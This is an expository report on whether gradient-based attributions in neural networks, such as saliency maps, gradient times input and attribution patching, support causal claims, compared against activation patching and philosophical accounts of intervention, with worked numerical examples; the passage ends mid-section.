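# When gradient attributions support causal claims about a neural network's behaviour

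## What are gradient attributions, and what is an intervention on a network?

A gradient attribution is a score for one part of a neural network's input or internal workings. It is computed from a derivative, which measures how fast the network's output changes as that part changes by a tiny amount. Researchers use these scores to explain what a network does. For example, a heat map over a photograph marks the pixels that the label "dog" is most sensitive to, and a ranking of a language model's internal parts starts with those that a particular answer is most sensitive to.

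People tend to read these scores as causal claims, such as that the bright pixels drive the label or that the top-ranked part produces the answer. Such claims are about what would happen if someone changed the pixels or the part. The direct way to test them is an intervention, which means making the change and observing the result. Gradients and interventions do not always agree, but gradients take so much less computation that they may be all anyone calculates for most parts of a large model.

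### The network as a chain of computations

After training, a network's weights stay fixed, and running it is a long calculation. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a list of numbers representing each word. Each step multiplies or adds numbers from earlier steps, or applies a nonlinear function to them, and the last step produces the output. An image classifier outputs a score for each label. A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers choose a single number to explain, called the output score and written M. It might be the score for "dog", or the score for one answer minus the score for another.

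The features of an input are its individual numbers or tokens. Components are the parts of the network between input and output whose values a researcher can read and set during a run. A neuron is a component that holds one number. An attention head is a larger component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its value is a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also counts learned features as components. These are directions in the network's internal values that a separately trained add-on picks out, ideally one direction per recognisable concept. Researchers can choose to treat a whole layer as one component, or each neuron at each token as a separate one.

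The derivative of M with respect to a feature is the change in M per unit of change in that feature, as the change shrinks towards nothing and the other features stay put. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all features. One could estimate it by nudging each feature in turn and rerunning the network, but a million features would then take a million extra runs. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, explain the way round this with a function of two inputs:

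y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

For y = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the forward pass computes ln 2 = 0.69, 2 × 5 = 10 and sin 5 = −0.96, which give y = 11.65. The backward pass works from y back to the inputs, computing the derivative of y with respect to each intermediate value. This derivative is 1 for the logarithm and the product, and −1 for the sine. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm, where the slope is 1/2, and the product, where the slope is 5, so the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + 5 = 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product, where the slope is 2, and the sine, where the slope is cos 5 = 0.28. Because the sine is subtracted, the derivative of y with respect to x₂ is 2 − 0.28 = 1.72.

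The rule is to multiply slopes along each route and add the results across routes, and it works the same way for a calculation with billions of steps. For a single output score, one backward pass gives every derivative. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing the whole gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times, however many inputs there are. The pass also goes through every intermediate value, so it gives the derivatives for the components as well as those for the features.

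### Saliency maps and gradient times change

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of a class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single input in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. The sign of each entry shows whether a slight increase in the corresponding feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. In one application, drug discovery, the vectors for a toxicity classifier agreed with what chemists already knew about which groups of atoms make a compound toxic.

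Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. For each pixel, they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each colour channel and showed the largest magnitude as brightness. They justified the map by starting from a linear classifier, where the weight on a pixel is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. They also interpreted the bright pixels as those where the smallest change moves the score most, which is already a claim about changing the input, though only very slightly.

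A saliency map doesn't account for how much a feature changes. Gradient times change does, by multiplying the derivative at the original value by δ, the size of the change. In the two-input function above, raising x₁ from 2 to 3 gives an estimate of 5.5 × 1 = 5.5. The true change in y is 5.41, because the logarithm flattens as x₁ grows. The estimate is "first-order", meaning that it uses the slope at the starting point and ignores how the slope changes after that.

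The best-known version sets the replacement value to zero. The change is then minus the input, and dropping the minus sign gives a score equal to the input multiplied by its derivative, usually written "gradient × input". *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this score as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that anyone who uses the score is comparing against an all-zeros input, whether they mean to or not. For white digits on a black background, zero is the background. For DNA sequences, the same team preferred to compare against the expected background frequencies of the four letters, or against shuffled copies of the sequence.

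### Interventions and their effects

An intervention sets a feature or component to a chosen value while the rest of the network computes as usual. Write a for the original value and δ for the change made to it. The effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set this beside the gradient estimate, ∇M · δ, which for a component with many numbers means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Δ itself involves no approximation. It takes two runs and a subtraction. (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the intervention with the do() notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation.)

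The simplest interventions change the input. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) describes an early example in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a small grey square across a photograph and recorded the class score at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. Bau notes that the grey square is arbitrary and that a blur or a circle would have worked too. This choice can change the measured effect, so an effect is always relative to the stated replacement.

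Components raise the same problem, since nobody knows in advance what the "absence" of an attention head looks like. Ablation means removing a component's contribution by setting its value to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small handles sentences with two names. They tried zeros first and got noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They switched to averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which remove information about which name matters but keep the information that a name belongs there.

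### Activation patching on one example

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second input, chosen to differ from the original in one controlled respect. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the two-name task. The original input is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The contrast input is the same except that Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". The output score M is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which should be positive on the original input and negative on the contrast input. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit for the other name by 3.56 on average, and was higher 99.3% of the time.

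The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the contrast input and save the value of every component.
2. Run the original input and record M.
3. Choose one component, say a single attention head. Run the original input again, and when the calculation reaches that head, overwrite its value with the saved one. Everything downstream computes as usual from the new value.
4. Read M again and subtract the M from step 2. The difference is Δ for that head.
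5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

Suppose M is 3 on the original input and −3 on the contrast input, and overwriting one head lowers M to 1. Then Δ is −2, a third of the change from 3 to −3. If overwriting another head leaves M at 3, Δ for that head is 0.

The choice of prompt pair affects which components patching can detect. Zeroing a head disturbs the output if the head carries anything the task needs, including the fact that the text is English or that a name should come next. Patching changes only what differs between the prompts, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) present as an advantage in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It therefore misses components that deal with what both prompts share. In this example, it also can't detect anything before the second clause's name, because GPT-2 reads from left to right and every value up to that point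 is identical in the two runs. Some noise remains. Nanda found that a constant term in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, whatever the sentence, which is a third of the typical gap on this task. Averaging over pairs with the roles swapped cancels this term.

The measured effect also depends on which prompt receives the inserted value. Nanda patches in the opposite direction, inserting values from the run in which John gives the bag into the run in which Mary does, and looks for components that restore the answer "Mary". The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", overwriting one of them in the John run changes nothing, because the other still produces that answer, but restoring either one in the Mary run brings the answer back. A statement of an effect therefore has to name the original input as well as the replacement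 value.

### Why people use gradients

Step 3 needs a fresh run for each component. GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs for one pair of prompts. Patching single neurons takes far more. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, and averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of runs again. Gradients need one backward pass. Counting a backward pass as two forward ones, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since it would be more sensible to patch whole layers first and then patch components only within the layers that matter.

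Nanda's write-up introduced attribution patching, which estimates the effects of activation patching for all components at once by multiplying each component's gradient by the change in its activation between the two inputs. This takes a forward pass on each input and a backward pass on the original. Nanda presents it as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous methods to test.

Checking every estimate with a real intervention requires the computation that the estimates were meant to avoid, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In practice, researchers check a short list of components, and the derivative is the only evidence about the rest, including those that the gradient ranked too low to make the list.

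### A model where the two agree

There is one kind of model in which none of this would matter. Take two features and the output score

M = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.

The original input has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so M is 5. The contrast input has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5. The derivatives are 3 and −2.

| Change to the original input | Gradient times change | M after the change | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 2 to 0 | 3 × (−2) = −6 | −1 | −6 |
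| x₂ from 1 to 5 | −2 × 4 = −8 | −3 | −8 |
| both | −6 − 8 = −14 | −9 | −14 |

The estimate is exact in every row, but the derivative alone misranks the effects of replacing x₁ and x₂. A saliency map would rank x₁ above x₂ because 3 is larger than 2. For this pair of inputs, replacing x₂ has the larger effect because x₂ changes more.

With δ included, the estimate is exact for a change of any size, because the slopes are 3 and −2 at every input. The effect of changing x₁ is the same whatever the value of x₂, and the effect of changing both is the sum of the separate effects. If the calculation includes a curved function, like the logarithm earlier, or multiplies two features together, the derivative at the original input no longer guarantees any of this.

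## Which causal claims could a derivative support?

The claim that a pixel region "drives" a label, or that an attention head "produces" an answer, could mean several things. A derivative is good evidence for some of them and poor evidence for others. Telling them apart requires a definition of causation. The interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), suits networks well. Very roughly, it holds that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y, and most of its detail concerns what counts as the right way.

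### What counts as an intervention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, also by Woodward, shows the difficulty with two examples. Suppose an experimenter sets a barometer's dial by hand, but checks the atmospheric pressure first and sets the dial to match. The dial will still go along with the weather, although it has no influence on it. Or suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because of the placebo effect. Taking the drug goes with recovery, but the drug did nothing. To exclude such cases, Woodward puts four conditions on an intervention on X with respect to Y:

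1. The intervention alone sets X, and cuts X off from whatever normally sets it.
2. The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the placebo effect does.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes the intervention, as the atmospheric pressure does.
4. The intervention leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the way from X to Y.

Overwriting a component in a network meets these conditions almost by construction, whereas experiments on patients or economies rarely meet them as fully. The new value does not depend on earlier layers, and the edit changes nothing else directly. The runs with and without the edit use the same input, so only the overwritten value can account for a difference between them.

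The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes the same operation using equations. He represents a system by one equation per variable, each standing for a separate mechanism. An intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the others unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x.

Even in a tiny network, a derivative can agree with an intervention when a correlation does not. Suppose two components, h₁ and h₂, both copy the input x, and the output score is M = 3h₁. Across many inputs, h₂ predicts M perfectly. But the intervention do(h₂ = 0) does not change M, because nothing after h₂ uses it. The derivative of M with respect to h₂ is likewise zero at every input.

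Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, show that a feedforward network is already a set of structural equations in Pearl's sense. The neurons are the variables, and the functions computed at each layer are the mechanisms. The process that produced the data is outside the network and causes its inputs. The paper assumes that input features do not cause one another, although they may share a cause. For example, neighbouring pixels resemble each other because they show the same scene, but one can be changed without changing the other. The assumption fails when a network's output becomes part of its next input, as when a language model writes text one token at a time. Intervening on an early token then also changes later tokens, and the derivative of a single next-token score leaves out that effect.

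Anyone who has a neural network's weights has all of its equations and can edit any of them, whereas in most sciences researchers are trying to find the equations.

### Pearl's ladder

Pearl also sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs, which *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies to research on the insides of language models. The lowest rung, association, is whether A goes together with B. The next, intervention, is whether changing A changes B. The highest, counterfactuals, is whether B would have been different in this particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support claims on a higher one.

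Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from the values in some layer, that supports the claim that the layer contains information about refusal. It does not show that the layer computes the refusal, since the values might merely accompany something else that does. If overwriting the layer's values changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This leaves open whether the layer is *the* refusal mechanism and whether the result would hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round the refusal). For a counterfactual claim, the researcher starts from one successful jailbreak prompt and looks for a change to the layer that would have made the model refuse it.

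Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently. Pearl's method is to infer the unobserved background factors from what happened, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the second step, which seems too strict for claims about the numbers inside a network. The weights and the original input determine the output score, so there are no unobserved factors to infer, and rerunning the same input with one value overwritten gives the counterfactual answer. The difficulty remains for claims about a concept, such as honesty, that someone has matched to those numbers.

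### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward separates several kinds of cause, and a small example helps to keep them apart. Let x₁ and x₂ be input features, and let

c = x₁² and M = c × x₂.

The original input has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, so the component c is 9 and the output score M is 18.

A feature is a total cause of M if some intervention on that feature alone would change M. Setting x₁ to 0 takes M from 18 to 0, so x₁ is a total cause. A feature is a direct cause if it still influences M when further interventions hold all the other listed variables at some fixed values. Eberhardt stresses in *Direct Cause* that this depends on which variables are listed. If the list contains only x₁, x₂ and M, then x₁ is a direct cause of M. If it also contains c, holding c at 9 leaves x₁ with no influence, and x₁ becomes an indirect cause that works through c. A feature is a contributing cause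 if it influences M along some route when interventions hold the variables off that route fixed.

Changing a cause has to alter its effect for at least one choice of the fixed values, not for every choice. Eberhardt explains why with a car. If the battery is dead, filling the tank will not start the engine, but fuel is still one of the causes of an engine starting. In the example, x₂ is like the battery, because no change to x₁ alters M when x₂ is 0.

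A variable can be a contributing cause without being a total cause when its effects along two routes cancel. If instead c = 2x and M = 6x − 3c, raising x by 1 adds 6 to M directly and subtracts 6 through c, so M is always 0. Then x is not a total cause of M, although it contributes along both routes. The ordinary derivative adds the two effects, 6 + 2 × (−3) = 0, so it measures total influence. To measure the direct effect alone, a researcher has to hold c fixed, which gives 6.

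Eberhardt also gives a harder case. Two systems have five variables each, two of them hidden, and x directly influences z in only one system. Surgical experiments on the three visible variables give identical results for both systems, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by setting the hidden variables as well. Nothing in a network has to stay hidden, so researchers can fix this problem. But it could return if a study lists only attention heads and ignores the layers between them.

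### Can anyone intervene surgically on part of a deep network?

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) applied Woodward's account to networks earlier and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It examined attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each token. Researchers had been displaying these weights as heat maps over text, much like saliency maps. Two studies from 2019 had cast doubt on the practice. Jain and Wallace found that scrambling the weights, or searching for very different ones, often gave the same output. Serrano and Smith found that they could set a large share of the weights to zero, in some cases more than 90%, without affecting the model's performance.

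Grimsley and colleagues argue that neither experiment was surgical, because attention weights depend on the layers before them and the experimenters did not hold all the other relevant variables constant. They conclude that attention weights cannot provide causal explanations at all, and they extend the worry to deep networks in general.

This doesn't follow from Woodward's conditions. An intervention is supposed to cut the weights off from earlier layers, and the variables between the weights and the output are allowed to change. Grimsley and colleagues illustrate their point with a diagram in which D influences H only through other variables. Holding those variables fixed removes the influence, and they take this to mean that the relationship resists surgical intervention. But it means only that D is not a *direct* cause of H, and D can still be a total cause. If the argument worked, it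 would also rule out activation patching for most of a network.

In the two experiments from 2019, particular changes to the weights left the output unchanged. This supports the narrower claim that a heat map of the original weights is not the only one compatible with that output. But Woodward's minimal test is whether *some* change would alter the output, and no number of changes that leave it the same can show that every change would.

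### Five claims that share the same verb

In the squared example, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, "x₁ drives M" and "c drives M" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Some change to x₁ would alter M | At least one intervention on x₁ has a non-zero effect | True, since setting x₁ to 0 lowers M by 18 |
| A small change to x₁ would alter M at a rate of 12 | The derivative at the original input is 12 | True, since 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
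| Removing x₁ would lower M by 18 | The effect Δ is −18 for a stated replacement value | True if the replacement is 0, but a replacement of 1 lowers M by only 16 |
| c carries the influence of x₁ | Giving c the value it would take after the change to x₁, with x₁ itself left alone, reproduces the effect | True, since setting c to 0 takes M to 0 |
| c does so across inputs | The same holds over a stated range of inputs | False for inputs with x₂ = 0, where M is 0 whatever c is |

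The derivative is the rate, so it settles the claim about the rate. It only estimates the effect of removal, and here the estimate is 12 × (−3) = −36, twice the true effect.

The input can affect a head, and the head can affect the answer, without any of the input's influence passing through the head. A head's value is a list of numbers. Suppose that swapping a name in the prompt changes only the first number, and that later layers use only the second. Activation patching correctly shows no influence through the head, since the head's value on the contrast input differs only in the number that later layers don't use. Gradient times change also correctly gives zero, because the first number has a derivative of zero and the second has a change of zero. A large gradient at the head, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that the head carries the name's influence.

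A component that passes the patching test may not be the only one that carries the effect. In the example, holding c at 9 while x₁ goes to 0 leaves M at 18, so none of x₁'s effect on M bypasses c. Real networks, however, often have redundant routes, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, call this overdetermination and say it leads to incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about patching results that researchers report as "the mechanism", since an effect at one set of components does not rule out an effect at another.

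A researcher making a causal claim across inputs has to say which inputs it covers. Joshi and colleagues suggest averaging the effect of removing a feature over a stated distribution of inputs, and checking whether the result holds when the removed feature is replaced in other ways. A single saliency map covers only one input, and it gives the output's rate of change with respect to each feature rather than the effect of removing it.

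### Why non-zero and zero derivatives are not equally informative

The claim that some change would alter the output is the weakest of the five, and the only one besides the rate that a derivative can prove. In the example, adding δ to x₁ changes M by Δ = 12δ + 2δ², so Δ/δ is 12 + 2δ. When δ is small but not zero, this ratio is close to the derivative, 12, so Δ can't be zero. Adding 0.1 to x₁, for instance, raises M by 1.22. A non-zero derivative guarantees that some change to the input would alter the output, so it establishes, without an experiment, that the input is a total cause in Woodward's sense.

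On a single fixed input, nudging a feature is a proper intervention, because adding 0.1 to a feature whose value is 3 is the same as setting it to 3.1. Eberhardt distinguishes surgical interventions, which replace a variable's normal causes, from softer ones, which push the variable while its normal causes still act. Adding 0.1 resembles the softer kind, but the two kinds are equivalent here because the feature's starting value is fixed.

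A more serious problem is that a non-zero derivative supports only a weak causal claim. In a typical image classifier, almost every pixel has a non-zero derivative, so almost every pixel is a cause of the score for "dog". Someone who points at a bright region on a saliency map usually means more than that its pixels have some effect on the score.

A derivative of zero is much harder to interpret. In the example, the derivative of M with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, and it can vanish for quite different reasons:

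- At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 it is zero, but raising x₁ to 3 would raise M by 18.
- At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 it is zero, and no change to x₁ alone would do anything, but x₁ would matter if x₂ changed as well.

The derivative would also be zero if two routes cancelled, or if the network ignored the feature altogether, and its value doesn't distinguish these cases. A zero derivative also doesn't show that small changes have no effect. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, any change to x₁, however small, alters M, but the effect shrinks faster than the change does. For example, changing x₁ by 0.1 changes M by 0.02.

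The asymmetry arises because one successful intervention is enough for something to count as a cause, while showing that it is *not* a total cause requires ruling out every intervention on it. If the derivative were zero at every value x₁ could take, with the other features held fixed, M would be constant and x₁ could not be a total cause in that setting. It could still be a contributing cause, or become a total cause in another setting. One backward pass cannot show that the derivative is zero everywhere, because it gives the derivative at only one value of x₁.

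### Are gradients causal evidence at all?

Some researchers would reject the first step of the previous argument. Chattopadhyay and colleagues grant that gradients measure how much perturbing an input would affect the output, but maintain that gradients "do not capture the causal influence" of the input. Yet the same paper defines the "individual causal effect" of setting a feature to a new value on one input, which is the effect Δ. It then shows that the derivative is the limit of that effect divided by the size of the change, so the derivative seems to be causal information too.

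Their real objection is that a gradient can be zero in flat regions where a feature still matters, and that its value depends on the other features. They propose the average causal effect instead. To calculate it, they set the feature to a value, average the output over the values the other features take in the data, and subtract a baseline. Their default baseline is the mean of that average over all the values the feature could be set to.

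Chattopadhyay and colleagues motivate this with the function y = ab, using integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input. With (2, 2) as the reference for (a, b), the method assigns a score of about 3.5 to a when the input is (3, 5), and about 51 when the input is (3, 100). They call this misleading because a moves from 2 to 3 in both cases.

But the effect of a does differ between the two cases. Moving a from 2 to 3 raises y by 5 when b is 5 and by 100 when b is 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article defines a causal effect relative to background circumstances because, in a non-linear system, the effect of a change depends on the values of the other causes. An attribution that gave a the same score on both inputs could not describe both effects, even if 3.5 and 51 are debatable measures of them.

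The average causal effect gives a the same score on both inputs. Suppose that b averages 10 in the data and that a could take any value from 0 to 4. Setting a to 3 gives an average output of 30, against a baseline of 20, so the average causal effect is 10. This is a reasonable summary across inputs but the wrong number for either of these two. The average can also hide a cause completely. If b is +10 half the time and −10 the other half, the average causal effect of a is zero at every value, although moving a from 2 to 3 shifts y up or down by 10 on every input.

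So one measure describes the effect of small changes to this input, and the other describes the effect of large changes across many inputs. Both are computed using derivatives. Averaging over the data for every possible setting would be slow and noisy, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the effect of large changes from the network's output at the average input, plus a correction based on second derivatives.

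Joshi and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers tend to claim more than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, they took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and compared the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of its method. They counted "correlates with" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was on a higher rung than the method for 53.5% of claims, and two rungs higher for 12.4%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

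These figures are uncertain. Language models sorted the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately on a claim's rung (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Treating some phrases as convention lowers the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the result to call the underlying findings unreliable. The codebook's examples of methods include probes, attention plots and patching, but not gradients, so the study doesn't measure how often people overstate what a saliency map shows.

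The paper does place gradients on the ladder in an appendix, but seems to place them wrongly. It describes the evidence from saliency maps, gradient × input and similar methods as "associational throughout", because nobody intervenes on the process that generates the data. This is true if that process is the world that produced the photograph, since a pixel gradient doesn't show what would happen if the dog in it moved. But the usual claim is about the network, and on that question the paper contradicts itself. A table elsewhere in the paper counts changing the prompt and observing the output as an intervention, while the discussion of saliency treats the change in output after removing a token as association.

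A gradient is interventional evidence about an extremely small change to one input. The rule that association does not support causal claims applies to people who have only observed a system. A backward pass uses the system's equations, which let us calculate the result of an intervention without performing it, just as an engineer can calculate how far a beam would bend without loading it. Joshi and colleagues are still right that a gradient doesn't establish how the model behaves in general. For larger changes, its usefulness as evidence depends on how far from the original input the slope stays about the same.

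## When does a derivative equal the effect of a real change?

In the squared example, where M = x₁² × x₂ with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, gradient times change gave −36 as the effect of setting x₁ to 0, but the true effect was −18. The derivative is 12 at the original input, and the method wrongly assumed it stays at 12, when it falls steadily to 0 as x₁ goes from 3 to 0. The derivative's average over that range is 6, which gives the true effect of 6 × (−3) = −18.

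### The average slope along the change

The same calculation works for any change to one feature. Split the change into many small steps. Over each step, the output changes by roughly the slope at that point times the length of the step, and the approximation improves as the steps shrink. Adding up the steps gives

Δ = δ × (average of the derivative between a and a + δ).

In the same way, the distance a car covers is its average speed times the time taken. Multiplying the gradient by the change is like using the car's speed at departure instead of its average speed.

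Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use this identity in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* to rewrite the effect of removing a feature. When a feature is set to zero and all others are held fixed, the output drops by the feature's value times the average derivative between zero and that value. If the component is a vector, the path is the straight line from the old vector to the new one, and the relevant derivative is the one in that direction.

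The identity holds only if the output changes without jumps. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the average slope is zero even when the output changes. Most neural networks consist of continuous functions, so they don't have this problem.

Gradient times change is therefore exact when the average slope along the path equals the slope at the start. This is guaranteed if the output is linear along the path, because the slope never changes. It can also happen by coincidence. For example, if M = a + a² − a³ and a moves from 0 to 1, the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1, which matches the true effect. But if a moves only to 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 and the true effect is 0.625. A gradient that matches the effect of one intervention may therefore be wrong for a smaller change to the same feature.

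### How large the error is

Zhang and Wang split the effect into three parts using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point:

Δ = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here g is the gradient at the original value, so g·δ is gradient times change. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the derivative with respect to number i changes as number j changes. Diagonal entries measure curvature in one number, and the others measure interactions between two. The expression δᵀHδ multiplies each entry by the changes to its two numbers and adds up the results. For a component that holds a single number, H is the second derivative, and the middle term is ½Hδ².

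The function f(a) = a² is the simplest case where the second-order term matters. Its slope at a = 1 is 2, and its second derivative is 2 everywhere, so there is no remainder after the second-order term.

| Change δ from a = 1 | First-order estimate, 2δ | Second-order term, δ² | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −3 | −6 | 9 | 3 |

With δ = 1, the slope rises from 2 to 4 and averages 3, so the effect is 3 and the estimate of 2 is a third too low. With δ = 0.1, the estimate is only about 5% too low, because the error shrinks with the square of δ while the effect shrinks roughly in proportion to δ. In the last row, the estimate has the wrong sign because the output falls until a reaches 0, as the gradient predicts, but then rises above its starting value.

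If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. Zhang and Wang estimated L by checking the Hessian at three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of the component-prompt pairs they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It can fail because the three points may miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, which would make the estimate of L too low.

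Some limit of this kind is necessary. For example, M = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) is a straight line with ripples 0.001 units high. Its slope at x = 0 is 1 + 10 = 11, so the gradient predicts that moving x from 0 to 1 will raise M by 11, but M actually rises by almost exactly 1.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove this as a theorem. They call an explanation informative if, once the prediction is known, it rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. Among all differentiable functions, a gradient is never informative, because for any function there is another with the same outputs on the whole sample and any chosen gradient at the original input. A tiny ripple at that input is enough to change the slope. Limiting how fast the gradient can change helps, as does knowing that it is stable around that input,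 but limiting only the gradient's size does not.

With a limit like that, a gradient gives a range for the effect. If the slope can't change by more than β per unit, the first-order estimate for a change of size δ is off by at most ½βδ². For a slope of 2, a β of 2 and a change of 1, the effect must lie between 1 and 3, and a² reaches 3 when a goes from 1 to 2. "Informative" is a weak standard, because a gradient meets it even if it only restricts the output in a tiny neighbourhood of the input. Such a gradient may provide almost no information about the effect of deleting a patch of an image. The theorem also assumes someone who can't rerun the model. Anyone who can rerun it needs only one run at the new value to find the effect.

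Statisticians have also argued over whether to use the derivative or the finite difference (Δ in this report). They call both "marginal effects" and usually report the derivative for continuous features. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue for replacing it with the finite difference. In one example, they add one room to a record in a housing dataset, change nothing else, and compare the predictions. They concede that a finite difference hides the shape of the function between the two points. For instance, the effect of 3 in the table might suggest that half the change would have an effect of 1.5, when the true figure is 1.25. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore propose reporting a measure of non-linearity alongside the finite difference.

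They also point out that a model's output can be nonlinear even when the score it is computed from is linear in the features. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get a logit, then converts the logit into a probability. Suppose the logit is 0, so the probability is 0.5, and a change to one feature raises the logit by 4. Multiplying the gradient by the change in the feature gives the exact rise in the logit. The same calculation for the probability gives a rise of 1, to an impossible 1.5, while the actual rise is about 0.48. So whether a gradient matches the effect of an intervention can depend on which output score the researcher chose.

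### Where the estimate is exact

For a linear model, the gradient times the change in input exactly equals the change in output for any change, however many features it involves, as in the earlier example with slopes of 3 and −2.

When a single feature changes, the output only needs to be linear in that feature while the others stay fixed. The product M = x₁x₂ meets this condition for both features. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the derivative-based estimate for setting x₁ to 0 is 2 × (−3) = −6, and M does fall from 6 to 0.

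Attention contains products like this, since each head multiplies attention weights by values computed from the tokens. If a weight of 0.2 multiplies a value of 1 and a researcher overwrites only the value, the gradient predicts the change in the product exactly. But replacing the token itself can change both. If the weight rises to 0.6 and the value to 3, the product goes from 0.2 to 1.8, an effect of 1.6. The first-order estimate is 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, half of that. Intervening on a single feature can therefore change two quantities that interact later in the network. Squaring is the extreme case, because the feature is multiplied by itself.

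Networks built from ReLU units have another kind of exactness. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as every unit stays on the same side of zero, each one either passes its input through or outputs nothing, and a network whose other operations are linear is then linear too. Take M = ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, where the slope is 1:

- Lowering x to 2 gives an estimate of −1 and an effect of −1.
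- Lowering x to 0 gives an estimate of −3 but an effect of −2, because the unit switches off at x = 1 and M stops falling.

In the second case, the slope is 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 2/3, and 2/3 × (−3) = −2. The path-average identity still holds, but the Taylor form fails. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, so the second-order term is 0 and doesn't account for the error. Zhang and Wang's bound assumes a smooth path, so it applies better to language models with smooth activation functions than to ReLU image classifiers.

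A researcher can check this condition by recording which units are on before and after the change. If the same units are on both times, the estimate is exact, because each unit's input moves in a straight line between two values on the same side of zero. Otherwise, the estimate is not guaranteed to be exact.

### Correct single effects that do not add up

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and a researcher wants to know what happens when both change to 0. The table compares four output scores.

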